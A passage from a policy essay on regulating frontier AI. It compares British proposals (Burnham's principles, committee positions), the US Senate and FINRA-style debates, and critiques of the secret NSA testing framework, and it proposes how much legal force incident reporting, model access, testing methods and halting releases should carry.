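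On 30 November, Burnham proposed four principles to start an international discussion:

- **Control:** people can tell when an AI is going wrong and intervene.
- **Transparency:** developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents rapidly.
- **Independent verification:** outside experts check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the laboratories.
- **AI for good:** governments seek the greatest benefit while closing down the risks.

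He also quoted a letter from AISI, which believes, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. Byrne told him the principles echoed many of the committee's. Transparency and verification correspond closely to the gaps on incident reports and independent checks, but Burnham didn't say whether a developer would have a legal duty to follow them. Six days later Reynolds said testing before release should not become a legal duty.

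The government has accepted much of the substance of the committee's position but resisted its main legal conclusion. Others are pressing it to go further. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an oversight body "with teeth" covering the entire AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, has called for testing before release to become the norm, which a government could pursue with or without a statute.

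### The American debate

On 29 September 2026, opponents in the US Senate blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. Six companies signed the White House accord on the same day, and Duball concluded that the country would stick to self-regulation.

A bill can be blocked in the Senate even if most senators support it, because a single senator can stop an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, and most contested bills need 60 of the 100 votes to get past a filibuster. The balance has since changed. The Democrats won both chambers in November, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys described in Uuk's newsletter, and the new Congress meets in January. But the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so a mandatory review still needs either his support or many Republican votes.

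Cato's writers defend the voluntary approach with reservations. Londono considers the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Four days earlier, commenting on a frontier AI framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, he had accepted that a federal framework could help both consumers and companies if it was a single statute that overrode state laws. Cato's position therefore leaves room for federal legislation. Its practical dispute with the sponsors of state laws is over what happens to those laws. If Congress passes an "AI safety act" that overrides SB 53 and replaces it with weaker requirements, developers will have fewer binding duties than they have now.

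Frazier's article concerns a design between voluntary and binding guidance. FINRA is a private body that American brokers generally have to join, and it writes and enforces rules for them under a federal agency's supervision. Some people want a similar body for AI. The constitutional difficulty is how much power a private body may exercise over companies. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the agency had reviewed the decision. A FINRA for AI would therefore need a capable government supervisor, though much of the idea's appeal is that it would spare the government that work.

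The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) takes a position between those of Cato and the state sponsors, arguing that self-regulation will work only if backed by binding enforcement or federal oversight.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, focuses on the quality of the evidence. It examines the secret US testing framework, under which the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before they release them to "trusted partners". Liu objects that nobody with the necessary expertise is in a position to catch an error, and that no published criteria determine who counts as a trusted partner.

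She proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models, while cleared government agencies keep the final decision. She also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what they do. The research centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. But they do depend on the Department of Defense, which makes them more credible as a check on companies than on the government. Adding their assessment would also use up some of the 30 days.

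Both proposals would leave the scheme voluntary. They are still relevant to the case for binding powers, because a decision checked by somebody outside the NSA is a much safer basis for a legal duty than one without that check.

### What neither approach reaches

Firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, and a British statute can't give inspectors the power to enter an office in San Francisco. Byrne's reply to Reynolds is that it can set conditions for selling in Britain. A developer will then compare its British profits with the cost of complying. Voluntary guidance has even less influence on a foreign developer that cares little about its reputation in Britain. International agreement would help both approaches, and the committee is collecting evidence for a global convention during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Three civil society groups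 have urged the EU to support Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board for AI, according to Uuk, but neither the board nor the convention exists yet.

Open-weight models are even harder to regulate. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. A regulator can fine the developer afterwards but can't recall the copies. The committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control. Binding rules can work before release if the regulator has jurisdiction over the developer. After release, officials have to regulate the businesses that use the model and strengthen the systems it might be used to attack. Neither voluntary commitments nor laws in one country have much effect on copies already downloaded in another.

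Authorities also need people who can check whether a company is telling the truth. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that Britain can't manage AI safety unless the government assembles the right skills. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, groups call for the EU to be able to verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a developer used and what its evaluations found. About 30 companies received the AI Office's first questions. If the office could thoroughly inspect three of them a year, chosen at random, each would face a 10% chance of inspection. A company breaking the rules would face the same chance of being caught if inspectors missed nothing, but only 5% if they missed half of all violations. The fine in the payoff example would then have to double to deter companies as much.

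A new law without new staff to enforce it may do harm, because customers will assume that somebody is checking compliance. Voluntary guidance can also go unchecked, but fewer people are likely to assume that a regulator is enforcing it.

### Matching legal force to the subject

Reporting, access, testing and halting a release don't need the same legal force, because the arguments above are stronger for some than for others. The following division seems the most defensible.

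| Subject | Legal force | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Binding on large developers | It is cheap, and goodwill fails after an accident |
| Access to models | Voluntary in normal times, with a legal power in reserve | Testers need cooperation, but a company shouldn't be able to refuse |
| Testing methods | Voluntary, with a duty to justify the method chosen | Methods change quickly and produce wrong results |
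| Halting a release | A narrow legal power | A firm that stops alone loses business to its rivals |

A binding duty is easiest to justify for incident reporting. A report costs little compared with training a model, it doesn't require settled methods for evaluating models, and reports are most useful when every developer submits them. A voluntary scheme will miss the worst incidents, because companies have the strongest reasons to hide those. Legislators should pair the duty with lenient treatment for prompt and honest reports, and reserve serious penalties for concealment. They should require small firms that only use somebody else's model to report incidents only to its developer.

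A regulator should rarely use its power to demand access to models. AISI or an equivalent would continue to agree tests with developers, and the regulator could demand a model only if its developer refused or kept delaying. Keeping the two bodies separate would let engineers continue talking to people who can't fine them. Because developers might stay away from Britain, as Reynolds fears, the British power should resemble the EU's as closely as possible and cover only models sold in Britain. The law should also specify who may see the weights and what testers may publish, since a leak from a government office would do widespread harm.

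Testing methods should remain in guidance, because a legal duty to pass an unreliable test would penalise careful firms and falsely reassure the public. But developers need some obligation to take the guidance seriously. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 has a useful mechanism for this. It gives employers a general duty to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable, and regulators approve codes of practice that explain how. An employer can depart from a code without breaking the law, but if prosecutors show that it did so on a relevant point, the court will find against it unless it proves that it met the duty in another way. Under a similar law, an AI developer could use a better test than the official one, as long as it could explain why the test was better. Officials could update the code each year without changing the duty.

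The power to halt a release needs the most care, because it can cost a company a great deal and officials will sometimes be wrong. Suppose the model in the earlier example, which earns €83 million a month, has a 1% chance of causing €10 billion of damage if released. The expected damage is €100 million, more than a month's earnings, so a month's delay is worthwhile if the extra testing would reveal the problem. But a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can withdraw it at the first sign of trouble. If that would prevent nine-tenths of the damage, the expected damage falls to €10 million and the delay isn't worth its cost. If the weights are open, nobody can withdraw the model, so the expected damage stays at €100 million.

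Officials should therefore use a halting power more readily against the publication of weights than against a service the developer can switch off. As Tech Policy Press proposed for the secret US framework, they should have to give written reasons and allow an appeal, and the appeal must be quick enough to matter. The halt should end after a few weeks unless they produce new evidence. An assessor outside the deciding agency, as Liu proposes, should check the test results first. Without such limits, a government could use the power to punish a company it dislikes or favour its rival, and developers would have good reason to keep their models away from that country's testers.
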